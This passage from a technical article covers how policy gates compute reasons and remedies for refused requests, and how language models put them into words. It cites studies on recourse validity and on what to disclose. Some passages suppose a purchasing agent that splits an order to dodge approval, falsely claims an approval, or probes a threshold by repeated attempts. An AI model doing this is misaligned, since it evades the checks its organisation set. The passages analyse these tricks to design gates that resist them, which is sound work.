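Adding up the hours also assumes that the changes are independent. If the new supplier's offer counted as the second quote, the first remedy would take 4 hours instead of 6. Artelt and colleagues mention separate research that uses causal models to capture such effects, but note that the causal model is often unknown in practice.

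The company asked for twelve monitors, so it may well fix the number. If it does, and the price stays the same, the total stays at $5,400 and drops out of every reason, which leaves {approval}, {supplier, review} and {quotes}. Only two remedies meet all three. Both require an approval and a second quote, plus either a new supplier (6 hours in all) or a review (23 hours in all).

### Finding the cheapest remedy with a solver

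When there are only a few facts, a program can try every combination of their values. The gate admits 21 of the 48 combinations for the monitors, so the program only has to measure how large a change each of those 21 requires. If the number is fixed at twelve, 16 combinations remain, and the gate admits three of them.

Larger contracts call for a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of statements. In a variant called MaxSMT, hard statements must hold, but the solver may violate soft ones for a penalty. To find a remedy, the builder marks as hard the clauses, the goal facts, the immutable facts and the statement that the gate admits the order. The other facts of the refused order become soft, each weighted by how difficult it is to change. The solver then satisfies every hard statement while minimizing the total weight of the soft statements it violates.

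For the monitors, "no manager has approved" would have a weight of 1, "there is only one quote" 2, "the supplier is not on the list" 3 and "the supplier has not passed a review" 20. Twelve soft statements, from "at least one" to "at least twelve", represent the number of monitors, and each has a weight of 1.5. Ordering six breaks six of them and loses a weight of 9, while ordering eleven breaks one and loses 1.5. The solver therefore also considers the option that the hitting sets missed. The soft statements have a total weight of 44, and the best solution keeps 38.

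The statements the solver drops form a minimal correction set, which Reinecke and Schupp define as a set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, though removing only part of it would not. Binding reasons correspond to minimal conflicts among the statements, and removing a minimal correction set breaks every such conflict, so this is the same duality expressed in constraints. However, a solver can return any remedy the clauses admit, including one that exploits a weak clause, such as splitting the order in two.

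A solver normally returns one set of new values, although the requester may prefer another. Reinecke and Schupp obtain the range in their turbine's message by quantifier elimination, which removes variables from a formula while preserving its constraints on the others. If the agent switched supplier but had no approval and only one quote, the procedure would give "six monitors or fewer" instead of "six monitors".

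A range is especially useful when somebody else has to make the change. Reinecke and Schupp simulate a chain of a wind turbine, a controller that sets the turbine's production goal, and a household that uses 6.5 units of power. When the wind is too weak for the goal, the turbine sends the controller the range of goals it could meet. At a wind speed of 6, the controller picks a lower goal. At a wind speed of 3, it must also send the household a request to use at most 4.55 units. The household switches off one of its three appliances and uses 4.5. At a wind speed of 1, the limit falls to 2.85 units. The household has to run at least two appliances, and the two smallest use 3.5 units, so it rejects the request and the turbine misses its goal. The monitors' remedies also depend on other people, since a manager may decline to approve the order.

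*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies MaxSMT to 87 penalties imposed by Taiwan's financial regulator. A language model translates the law into hard constraints and the facts of each case into soft ones, and the solver Z3 looks for the smallest change to the facts that would have avoided the penalty. The cases contain 31 constraints on average, and Z3 takes about 4 milliseconds per case. The model's translation was correct at the first attempt in 75 cases (86%). Translation errors matter because the solver computes an exact remedy for whatever rules it receives, even if those rules misstate the law.

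In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk-based requirement. At that level the law requires it to submit and carry out an improvement plan, remove the responsible person and get approval for certain dealings in assets. The insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out. Z3 returned one change, which was to carry out the plan.

The recommendation may leave out part of what the insurer has to do. Hsia and colleagues let the solver assign any value to a fact that the case description does not mention. The facts they list do not include the removal or the asset approval, so Z3 could treat both as done without counting either as a change. A gate that left unknown facts open like this would recommend remedies that depend on unstated conditions. It should either treat a missing fact as unfavourable or list the assumption next to the remedy.

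The same case shows why weights matter. Hsia and colleagues give each fact a weight of 1 unless regulatory priorities suggest otherwise. By their summary of the rules, an insurer with capital of at least 200% needs no corrective measures, so nearly doubling this insurer's capital would also count as one change. With equal weights, that is no larger a change than carrying out a plan.

### Weighting attributes by how changeable they are

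Hours are a natural unit for a purchase, but an organisation may have no such estimate for every attribute of every user. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) instead scores each attribute by how hard it is to change. The paper covers attribute-based access control, in which a gate decides based on attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances. By default, circumstances score 0 to 40 points, user attributes 50 to 90 and resource attributes 80 to 100. An organisation can adjust these ranges as it gains experience. A remedy's score is the sum of the scores of the attributes it changes.

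Chowdary and Sural store the policy as a tree in which each level tests one attribute. The gate denies a request at the point where no branch matches it. The program then searches nearby branches from that point for one that ends in an admission. Moving up the tree adds nothing to a path's score, while moving down a branch that differs from the request adds that attribute's weight. Limits on the number of steps and changes keep the search short.

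The order in which the tree tests attributes greatly affects the search for a remedy. On a synthetic policy with 1,000 rules, the search found no remedy for any denied request within the limits when the tree tested the most informative attributes first. When the tree tested the hardest attributes to change first, the search found a remedy for 95% of the same requests, in about 1.2 milliseconds on average. With this order, denials tend to occur low in the tree, close to the attributes that a requester can change. Testing the easiest attributes to change first produced slightly easier remedies on both synthetic policies but took five to six times as long.

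The search adds a fixed penalty for each changed attribute, whatever the size of the change. Changing an order to eleven monitors would therefore add the same penalty as changing it to six, so the method suits categories such as roles and departments better than amounts.

The paper's worked example also contains a remedy that would fail. A manager in HR with medium clearance requests access, and the smallest change the paper gives is a move to Finance, at 50 points. None of the example's three rules admits a manager in Finance with medium clearance. One rule admits a manager in HR with low clearance, so the smallest change that works is from medium to low clearance, at 70 points. A gate can catch such mistakes by evaluating the changed request before recommending the change.

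An organisation may want to keep some attributes out of its explanations, and Chowdary and Sural measured how this affects the requester. They hid a growing share of the policy's conditions and excluded any remedy that involved the hidden ones. With 80% of the conditions visible, the search still found a remedy for every request. It found one for only 53% of requests when half the conditions were visible, and for none when 30% or fewer were. The remedies it did find were also more demanding.

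### Repairs that come with a proof

Sankar and colleagues recommend a change only together with a proof that the gate would admit it. Their search looks for an edited version *x′* of the arguments *x* in an agent's tool call such that

$$\exists x' \in C:\ \text{EditOK}(x, x') \wedge D(c(x')) = \text{allow}$$

Here *C* is a finite list of candidate edits, EditOK tests whether an edit preserves what the user wants, and *c(x′)* is the edited call together with the original evidence and history. For example, if an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

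The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference. For each one, it tries to prove that the edit preserves the user's intent and that the policy admits the edited call. It evaluates concrete conditions directly and passes those that involve unknown values to an automated reasoner. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof written in the language, then verifies the result. The search returns the first candidate with a complete proof. An error in the search can therefore cause it to miss a repair, but not to recommend a call that the policy forbids. The guarantee is weaker for intent, because the proof only shows that the edit passes EditOK as somebody wrote it.

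Sankar and colleagues ran the search on 1,613 denials recorded in simulated customer-service tasks. Only 252 of these were caused by argument values, which editing the call can fix. Fixing most of the others required a different tool, an earlier step such as authentication, or the customer's approval. For 344 denials there was nothing to fix, because the agent had already carried out the action or the policy did not allow it.

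The search proved a repair for 88 of the 252 denials (35%). It had candidate edits for only 205 of them, so a longer list of candidates might have helped. The results varied widely between rules:

| Rule that the call failed | Denials | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in a shop | 65 | 64 |
| Requests for payment of a phone bill | 58 | 4 |
| Flight changes | 52 | 18 |
| Flight bookings | 38 | 0 |
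| All other rules | 39 | 2 |

Nearly three quarters of the repairs changed the refund for a return to the original payment method. Another 18 replaced a travel certificate with a card as payment for a flight change. These corrections are useful, but they come from rules with a few obvious alternatives. They also alter where a customer's money goes, which may not be what the customer intended, so an agent should probably ask before making such a change.

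Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds per denial and at most 70. Compiling a file of up to 416 recorded denials took 43 to 50 seconds, but nearly all of that was spent loading Lean and its mathematical library, which a running gate could do once in advance.

The search ran offline, after the tasks had ended, so no agent received a repair, though in a separate experiment the agents did receive the failed rule and a hint. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the proposed call on its own later in the task, and it completed the task in 16 of them. It completed the task in only 7 of the other 66 cases. The gap is encouraging, but it does not show that delivering repairs would raise success, because an agent that can find the right correction by itself is probably better at the rest of the task too.

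The method is also limited to editing the call. For the monitors, the search could change the quantity and the supplier, so it could find the order for six monitors from an approved supplier. If EditOK required twelve monitors, the search would find nothing, because no edit to the order can create an approval or a second quote. The six-hour remedy would still exist, but the agent would have to obtain the approval and the quote before resubmitting the order.

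### How hard the search can get

Choosing the smallest set of facts that addresses every reason for a denial is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The difficulty of finding the smallest change that alters the outcome depends on the type of learned model. In their survey, Artelt and colleagues report that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for decision trees, single decision diagrams and perceptrons (the simplest neural networks), but is NP-complete for larger neural networks and for ensembles of several models. Even for a single decision diagram, it becomes NP-complete if the changed case must also pass a plausibility test computed by a neural network.

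They also prove that accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier. For neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' combined score within even an exponential factor of the best, unless P = NP. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to look for an explanation that is good enough to use instead of the best one.

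Like the results on listing reasons, these worst-case results matter little for a few dozen written clauses. But the search can become slow if the remedy must also be realistic, as Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) found in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*. They require a changed record to keep certain attributes fixed and to be consistent with the other records in a database. In their example, a classifier predicts that a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan costs less than $1 million. An ordinary method suggests that it would cost more with six bedrooms, although no Manhattan property in the data has more than four.

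Across four datasets, between 56% and 100% of the changes proposed by DiCE, a widely used method, broke at least one such constraint. Asael and colleagues therefore alternate between letting DiCE propose a change and moving the result to the nearest realistic record, then checking that the outcome still changes. Finding the nearest realistic record is NP-hard. On census data, a direct formulation for a solver took more than five hours for a single record, largely because the solver had to compare it with many others. Reusing earlier work and leaving out irrelevant records made this step up to 63 times faster.

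A gate needs constraints of this kind when its facts depend on each other. Without them, it may recommend an impossible remedy, such as listing a supplier without the review that listing requires. A few such rules add little computation, but the amount grows when the gate has to compare each possible remedy with thousands of past orders.

The contract may also change while the requester is acting on the remedy. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter version of the problem, in which a remedy must work under every plausible variation of the model. Suppose the company were considering lowering the approval threshold to $2,500. The order for six monitors, at $2,700, would then need an approval. The six-hour remedy already includes one, so it would pass under both thresholds. Checking a few announced changes to a contract takes little work and is most worthwhile for slow remedies such as the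 20-hour review.

### Showing that no remedy exists

Sometimes no change the requester can make would get an order admitted. Suppose the company needs a particular model of monitor, only the current supplier sells it, and that supplier refuses to undergo a review. The supplier and the review are then both immutable for this order. The reason {supplier, review} contains nothing else, so by the duality no remedy exists, and obtaining an approval and a second quote would not get the order admitted.

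To determine whether a denied request has a remedy, the gate fixes the goal facts and the immutable facts at their actual values, leaves all the others open, and uses a solver to check whether any version of the request could be admitted. If the solver proves that no version can be admitted, there is no remedy. Deletion filtering can then reduce the fixed facts to a binding reason, which serves as a certificate that anyone can check without repeating the search. For the monitors, anyone checking the certificate need only read clause 2 and confirm that it fails whenever the supplier is neither listed nor reviewed.

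Such cases may be common under benefit rules. Arunkumar V examined combinations of facts with two or more reasons for denial and found that the goal and immutable facts alone forced the denial in 45% of them for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. The share was 15% for Cedar's document-sharing example and zero for the other three systems. These figures again count every combination equally, but they suggest that a benefits office should check whether a remedy exists before it advises anyone to reapply.

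A search can fail to find a remedy even when one exists. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own repairs, since they try only a finite list of edits. In *EXTree*, one arrangement of a policy as a tree yielded no remedies, while another yielded them for 95% of the same requests. If a search stops at a time limit or runs out of candidates, the gate should report that it found no remedy, not that none exists.

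Language models are unreliable at determining whether a case can be brought into compliance. Hsia and colleagues tested a model on 63 cases that could be and 24 that they had made impossible by adding a contradiction, such as requiring a high capital ratio while setting capital to zero. Without a solver, the model classified 50 of the 63 solvable cases as impossible and 8 of the 24 impossible cases as solvable. The solver Z3 scored 100% on the same test, but only because its own answers were used as the answer key.

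A certificate also depends on which facts the builder marked as immutable. Arunkumar V acknowledges that he chose these facts for his benchmark and that choosing differently would change which denials have a remedy. Some facts that nobody can change today will change with time, such as an applicant's age or a supplier's refusal to be reviewed. A gate that reports that no remedy exists should therefore list the facts it held fixed, so that a requester can point out any that have changed or were never immutable.

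## Putting the reasons and the remedy into words

Once a gate has computed the binding reasons and a remedy, it must state them in sentences the requester can act on. Organisations increasingly leave the whole explanation to a language model, which receives the rules, the request and the decision. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on this task and found that an explanation can be true and cite the right rule but still lead to a second refusal.

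### The family that owned a home

In one of his cases, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its assets exceed the limit and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission under eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations. The model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, and its only stated reason for refusal was the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

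The model also gave the limit as $100,000, the figure in the text of the rule. The Department of Housing and Urban Development adjusts that figure every year, and HUD (2024) lists $105,574 for 2026. A family that aimed for $100,000 would give up over $5,000 more than it had to, so an explanation should use the values the gate applies.

Even an explanation that gave both reasons would not be enough to show the family a remedy. The rule exempts a family that is offering its home for sale, so listing the home would remove ownership as a reason for denial, even before a sale. Giving the home to a relative would also remove that reason, but the home's value would still count towards the family's assets, because the definitions in eCFR's *Section 8 and Public Housing, and Other HUD Assisted Housing* include anything a family has parted with below market value in the two years before it applies.

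### Recourse validity

Gemma's explanation lacks recourse validity. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites, with the goal held fixed, would turn the refusal into an admission. Let *F* be all the facts, *x* the refused request and *D* the gate's decision, and let Δ be the facts that the explanation *e* cites as reasons, leaving out any goal facts. Then

$$\text{RV}(e) = 1 \iff \text{some } y \text{ has } y_{F \setminus \Delta} = x_{F \setminus \Delta} \text{ and } D(y) = \text{allow}$$

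By hitting-set duality, such a *y* exists exactly when Δ shares a fact with every binding reason. If an explanation cites a single reason, Δ is that reason, so the explanation has recourse validity only if the reason shares a fact with each of the others. The family's two reasons, {assets} and {home}, have no fact in common, so an explanation that cites only one of them lacks recourse validity. If all the reasons share a fact, citing any one of them is enough. A stricter version, actionable recourse validity, also holds the immutable facts fixed.

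The definition is easy to satisfy, because it requires only that a working change exist. If the monitors' supplier were on the approved list, the remaining reasons would be {total, approval} and {total, quotes}, which both include the total. An explanation that cited only the missing approval on an order over $5,000 would therefore have recourse validity, since an order for six monitors would pass. But the agent would probably get the approval, resubmit the order for all twelve, and be refused for lack of a second quote.

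An explanation can also satisfy the definition by citing every fact the requester could change, relevant or not. Arunkumar V therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to at least one binding reason.

### Twenty models and seven rule systems

The experiment used the seven rule systems whose denials he had counted. From each he drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for 420 in total. He usually gave the models the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered each prompt five times. Including the other prompts he tried, the experiment produced 141,750 explanations.

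Qwen3-14B, one of the 20 models, also read every explanation, including its own, and listed the facts each one cited. A program then used the gate's rules to check whether changing those facts could get the request admitted. All the results depend on that extraction. Arunkumar V, the study's only author, labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse validity for 95% of them. Where they disagreed, the extractor was usually more lenient, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

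The first two columns of figures below describe the rules and cover every denial with two or more reasons. The last two give the share of explanations from the 11 smallest models (8 to 21 billion parameters) that have recourse validity.

| Rule system | No single reason is enough | Nothing the requester can change is enough | Small models, usual prompt | Small models, asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
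| Cedar, GitHub example | 0% | 0% | 91% | 98% |
| Cedar, document sharing | 95% | 15% | 71% | 92% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed repositories | 100% | 0% | 49% | 84% |
| Food assistance | 95% | 45% | 41% | 78% |
| Public housing | 100% | 86% | 20% | 58% |
| Student aid | 99.8% | 70% | 19% | 47% |

The small models did best on the GitHub example, where one reason is always enough, and worst on two of the benefit rules. Each system was reduced to between 5 and 10 facts, and the food assistance rules cover only one-person households. Real regulations have more conditions, which would probably make the task harder.

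Larger models did much better. On denials with several reasons, the share of explanations with recourse validity ranged from 23% to 70% among the small models, from 44% to 97% among four open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, and from 92% to 99% among five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Size was not the only factor, since Gemma-4-31B scored 97% while Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, scored 54%.

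Every small model did worse than a program that picked the same number of facts at random from those belonging to at least one reason. Random picks are spread over several reasons, while a model that uses its few sentences to describe one reason omits the others.

All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Binding reasons | Small models | Small models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest change |
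|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Only 34 of the denials had four or more reasons, so the last row is the least certain. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort (Haiku at its default). When Arunkumar V reran three of them at high effort on those 34 denials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

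### Why correctness checks miss the failure

A builder might try to catch bad explanations by checking whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar V measured how well such checks work using AUROC, the probability that a check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity than to a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One check tested whether an explanation contained a reason that the gate had recorded. For the small models, its AUROC was 0.93 on denials with a single reason, because a true reason is then all the requester needs, but 0.49 on denials with several reasons. Across all 20 models, 17,859 explanations of denials with several reasons cited at least one binding reason in full, and 37% of these explanations would still have left the requester refused.

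Asking a language model whether the reasons were correct worked hardly any better. Three models each judged 2,800 explanations and rated 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Because most of the explanations contained a true reason, these ratings barely separated the helpful ones from the rest, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62.

The judges also had to predict whether the gate would admit the request if the person changed the cited facts and nothing else. To answer, a judge has to work through the rules that the explanation left out. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67, so asking the right question works only with a strong judge. Arunkumar V could tell which judges were strong enough only because he had the exact answers.

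*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with decisions about contracts, administrative rules and basketball trades. In the paper's example, two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the correct decisions came with missing or inconsistent grounds. The best of 17 existing evaluators detected these with an AUROC of only 0.58, and a model Zhao and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.69.

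However, complete grounds and recourse validity are different standards. In Arunkumar V's study, 23% of the explanations with recourse validity left out at least one reason. An explanation can also be complete yet cite only facts that the applicant cannot change.

### What improves an explanation

Arunkumar V compared several ways of getting better explanations. He tried all of the following on the same three small models, using the 210 denials with several reasons:

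| What the model received or had to write | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| What the person would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explanation to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Note with every rule that caused the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Note, given the facts in the smallest change | 90% | 79% | 58% |
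| Explanation of all the computed reasons | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking what the person should change made almost no difference. The model still had to find the other reasons, and the prompt had no instruction to look for them. Addressing the person helped mainly because it removed the length limit, since the gain disappeared when the limit of two to four sentences stayed in place.

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised scores by 14 to 61 points for each open model that had been below 90%. But the explanations were longer and less precise, with the small models citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3. Naming every rule also reveals more about the contract to an attacker.

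Letting a model reason before it answered had an effect of similar size. The scores of four open models rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. For two of them, combining reasoning with the request for every rule gave 97% to 98% overall, and 84% to 90% on denials with four or more reasons.

Supplying the computed reasons gave the best result for all three small models in the table. This is encouraging for gate operators, because the gate needs little computation to find those reasons and a small model can then write the text. Supplying only the smallest change worked less well, partly because the scoring counted facts presented as reasons and ignored those that appeared only as advice.

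### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, so Arunkumar V also tested the changes the explanations proposed. A second extraction step listed each proposed change with its new value, and the program applied exactly those changes to the request and reran the decision.

When the three small models had to state what the person should change, more than 80% of their explanations proposed something usable. Making the proposed change got the request admitted in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. When 13 models, including Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, could write to the person at any length, their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

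Advice from the three small models worked more often, in 30% to 69% of cases, when the prompt identified the smallest change. These rates are still low, perhaps because the prompt listed only the facts to change and their current values, so the models had to choose the new ones. A gate that has computed a remedy also has the new values and should include them in the prompt.

He did not check the second extraction step by hand, so these figures are less certain than those for recourse validity. He also used six language models in place of human readers, testing them on 120 denials whose reasons had no facts in common. When the models received one correct reason, the facts they chose to change covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When they received all the reasons, this rose to between 11% and 96%, depending on the model. The comparison favours complete explanations, but people may read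 and act differently from the models. Arunkumar V cites user studies in which a list of reasons helped people as often as a suggested change did, but those studies covered only denials with a single reason.

### Models explaining their own decisions

Research on how well models explain their own decisions is less encouraging. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify every case in three small datasets, for example whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They then asked each model how a case would have to differ for the model's own answer to change. Because they had the model's answer for every combination of values, they could identify the smallest change that worked.

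Without further instructions, the models nearly always proposed a change that altered their answer, but on average only 2.9% of the proposals were the smallest possible. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house's description so that the house would be classed as expensive, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change, they found it in 14.9% of cases on average, and most of their proposals were too small to alter the answer. On the income dataset, the share of proposals that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

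Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the models' answers were stable enough and that several models, including o3, could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own behaviour. None of 30 reasoning traces from one model contained such an attempt, and instructing the model to make one raised the share of its proposals that worked only from 21% to 23%.

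The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling of a model's size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that changed its own answer. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first made its edits smaller and more like a person's reasoning, but often less likely to change the answer, so an explanation can look better while describing the model less accurately.

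Explaining a gate's refusal is easier for a model than explaining its own answer, where it has no written rules to consult and must guess how it would respond to a different case. With a gate, the model can read the clauses and work through a change one clause at a time. This may be why reasoning helped so much in Arunkumar V's study, while Mayne and colleagues saw no benefit from it. When Arunkumar V withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, its score fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%.

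If a clause leaves the judgement to a model, such as whether a business justification is convincing, the harder task returns.

### Compute, render, parse back, re-run

The gate should compute the reasons itself, even when a model could look for them by querying the gate. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave models a refused or admitted request, but not the rules. The models had up to 30 turns to submit altered requests and test whether a set of facts forced the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact binding reason in 58% of cases, or 75% when it was also told, in one sentence, to drop unnecessary facts. Deletion filtering, which only tests whether sets of facts force the decision, always finds an exact binding reason, using one test per fact. A small model trained on 2,000 examples of deletion filtering found one in 92% of cases under the rules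 it had trained on, but in 48% under three unfamiliar policies.

Arunkumar V concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should come from the decision function and that the test of them should be whether acting on them works. A gate can apply both ideas to each refusal before sending it:

1. **Compute.** The gate finds all the binding reasons and the cheapest remedy, including the new value of each changed fact.
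2. **Render.** A template or a language model turns these into text. If a model writes it, the prompt contains every reason and every new value. If no remedy exists, the text says so and lists the facts that the gate held fixed. Arunkumar V did not measure whether models tell applicants this on their own.
3. **Parse back.** A separate program, probably another language model, reads only the finished text and the list of possible facts and values. It returns the facts given as reasons and the changes proposed.
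4. **Re-run the gate.** The gate checks that the reasons in the text match the computed ones. It then applies the proposed changes to a copy of the request, ignoring any change to a goal fact, and evaluates that copy without carrying out the action. It sends the text only if the copy passes.

If the text fails either check, the gate can trigger another draft or use a template instead. The parser must not have access to the computed answer, because it might then report a change that the text does not contain.

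It is safer for the parser to miss a stated fact, which only makes the gate reject a good draft, than to fill in a missing step, which could let a bad draft through. When Arunkumar V gave models the smallest change, the extractor missed a fact in 2% to 8% of their explanations even though it appeared there word for word. The risk of passing a bad draft is a reason to prefer templates for benefits and other decisions where a second refusal would be harmful. With twenty clauses, someone can write a sentence for each by hand. The check is still useful with a template, because someone may change a clause without updating its sentence.

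### A refusal for the monitors

For the purchase request, with the number of monitors fixed at twelve, the text could be:

> We refused your order for 12 monitors ($5,400) for three reasons:
>
> - The order is over $5,000, and the approval system has no manager's approval for it.
> - The supplier is not on the approved list and has not passed a security review.
> - The order is over $3,000, and you have only one quote.
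>
> To get the 12 monitors, you will need to do all three of the following and submit the order again:
>
> - Switch to a supplier on the approved list.
> - Get a second quote.
> - Ask a manager to approve the new order in the approval system.
>
> This should take about 6 hours. If you do only some of these, we will have to refuse the order again. If you need to keep the current supplier, you can request a security review instead of switching, which brings the total to about 23 hours.

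The approval comes last so that the manager approves the order with its new supplier. The text also specifies where the approval has to appear, because an agent might otherwise add a sentence to its request claiming to have it.

The parser should return all three reasons from this text, along with three changes: a listed supplier, at least two quotes and a recorded approval. The gate applies these changes to a copy of the order and admits the copy. It then repeats the test with the security review in place of the new supplier, and admits that version too.

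A draft that cited only the missing approval would fail, because the copy would still break clauses 2 and 3. A draft that recommended six monitors from an approved supplier would also fail. Changing the quantity would not affect the gate's decision, and switching supplier alone would leave the order without an approval or a second quote.

The gate can also test the warning that making only some of the listed changes is not enough, by leaving out one change at a time and checking the order again. The order fails clause 1 without the approval, clause 2 without the new supplier, and clause 3 without the second quote.

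## Deciding what to disclose and what a refused person is owed

The refusal drafted for the monitors reveals much of the company's contract, including both price thresholds and the two ways to get a supplier accepted. An honest agent needs all of that to get its monitors, but someone who wanted to avoid the approval could also use it to split the purchase into two $2,700 orders of six monitors each.

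Arunkumar V thinks how much to disclose depends on the kind of decision. Giving every reason for an access-control denial can help an adversary probe the policy. For benefits, he gives more weight to the time and money an applicant loses through a second refusal, and concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should include every reason, or at least warn that there is more than one.

### Which facts are risky to reveal

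A reason is most useful to an attacker when it concerns a fact the attacker can hide or fake. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) gives the example of a document that one Austrian member submitted and no other Austrian member may read. Another Austrian member who hides her nationality from the gate gets access. If a refusal cited her nationality, she would learn which fact to hide.

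The paper takes up an earlier definition of a safe policy, by Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, under which the gate should grant an incomplete request only if it would also have granted the complete one. Let *x* be the complete set of facts and *x_S* the part of it that reaches the gate. The condition is then

$$D(x_S) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; D(x) = \text{allow} \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq F$$

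The 2013 paper is about whether a program can automatically check if a policy resists such attacks, producing a counterexample if the policy fails and a formal proof if it passes. A builder who runs such a check learns which facts a requester could benefit from hiding, and can leave those facts out of the refusal until someone fixes the clause.

The check doesn't cover forged facts, so the builder also has to look at where each fact comes from. Telling the purchasing agent that it needs a manager's approval is fairly safe, because the gate reads approvals from a system the agent can't write to. If the company instead accepted any order marked "urgent", and the agent filled in that field itself, explaining the rule would show the agent how to get any order accepted. Replacing the field with trusted evidence is better than withholding the explanation, since an attacker may discover the rule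 anyway.

Withholding reasons also may not hide a threshold from a requester who can keep trying. Suppose that an order fails only clause 1, the one on approvals, and that the gate answers only yes or no. By halving the range each time, an agent could find the threshold to the nearest dollar, among totals up to $10,000, in at most 14 attempts, though it would have to cancel any orders the gate admitted along the way. If the order also failed clause 2, the answer would always be no and the agent would learn nothing about the threshold. But if the gate listed the failed clauses, the agent could still find the threshold by checking whether clause 1 was listed, and clause 2 would keep any order from going through. A limit on repeated attempts is therefore more important for a gate that gives full reasons.

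Withholding reasons can also weaken security. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators resolve access-denied problems and found that they often grant too much access, in many cases because they change settings by trial and error until the denial goes away. Xu et al. identify the lack of adequate feedback as one fundamental cause of these mistakes. An administrator who knew which condition had failed could change only that condition.

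### Know and Cue

Research on this conflict goes back at least to *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004), which presented Know, a framework that advises refused users on how to get access while keeping confidential parts of the policy hidden. Kapadia and Sampemane knew of no earlier attempt to do both. They were particularly concerned with permissions that depend on circumstances such as the time of day or room temperature, which change unpredictably, so a user can hardly guess why a door that opened yesterday is closed today.

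Know represents the policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one yes-or-no condition at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "allow" or "deny". With the number of monitors fixed at twelve, a diagram for the purchase could test the approval, then the quotes, then whether the supplier is on the list, and last whether the supplier has passed a review. A "no" on the approval or the quotes leads straight to "deny".

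Know also uses cost functions to rank the possible changes. One way to combine these with the diagram is to label every branch with a time. The time is zero if the branch agrees with the order as it stands, and otherwise it is how long the change would take. A standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the fastest remedy, which is the route from the top of the diagram to "allow" with the lowest total time. For the monitors, that is the 6-hour route through a listed supplier. The only other route goes through a review and takes 23 hours.

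Before Know returns any feedback, it checks a second policy, called a meta-policy, that sets what the user may learn. Suppose the company let its agents learn about security reviews but kept the approved list secret. Know could not suggest the route through a listed supplier, so the agent would receive advice that takes 23 hours to follow instead of 6. The company should have a reason for keeping the list secret, since doing so would delay this one order by 17 hours.

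*Cue* (2010) brought the idea to XACML, a widely used policy language from OASIS. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the XACML policies into rules for Prolog, a logic programming language.
2. It runs a query with the details of the denied request to find the conditions that failed.
3. It reports a failed condition if the meta-policy permits.

The meta-policy is also written in XACML, so administrators can use one language to manage what people may do and what they may learn. Cue is meant to give feedback even on requests that the policy doesn't cover, which matters because administrators rarely foresee every case.

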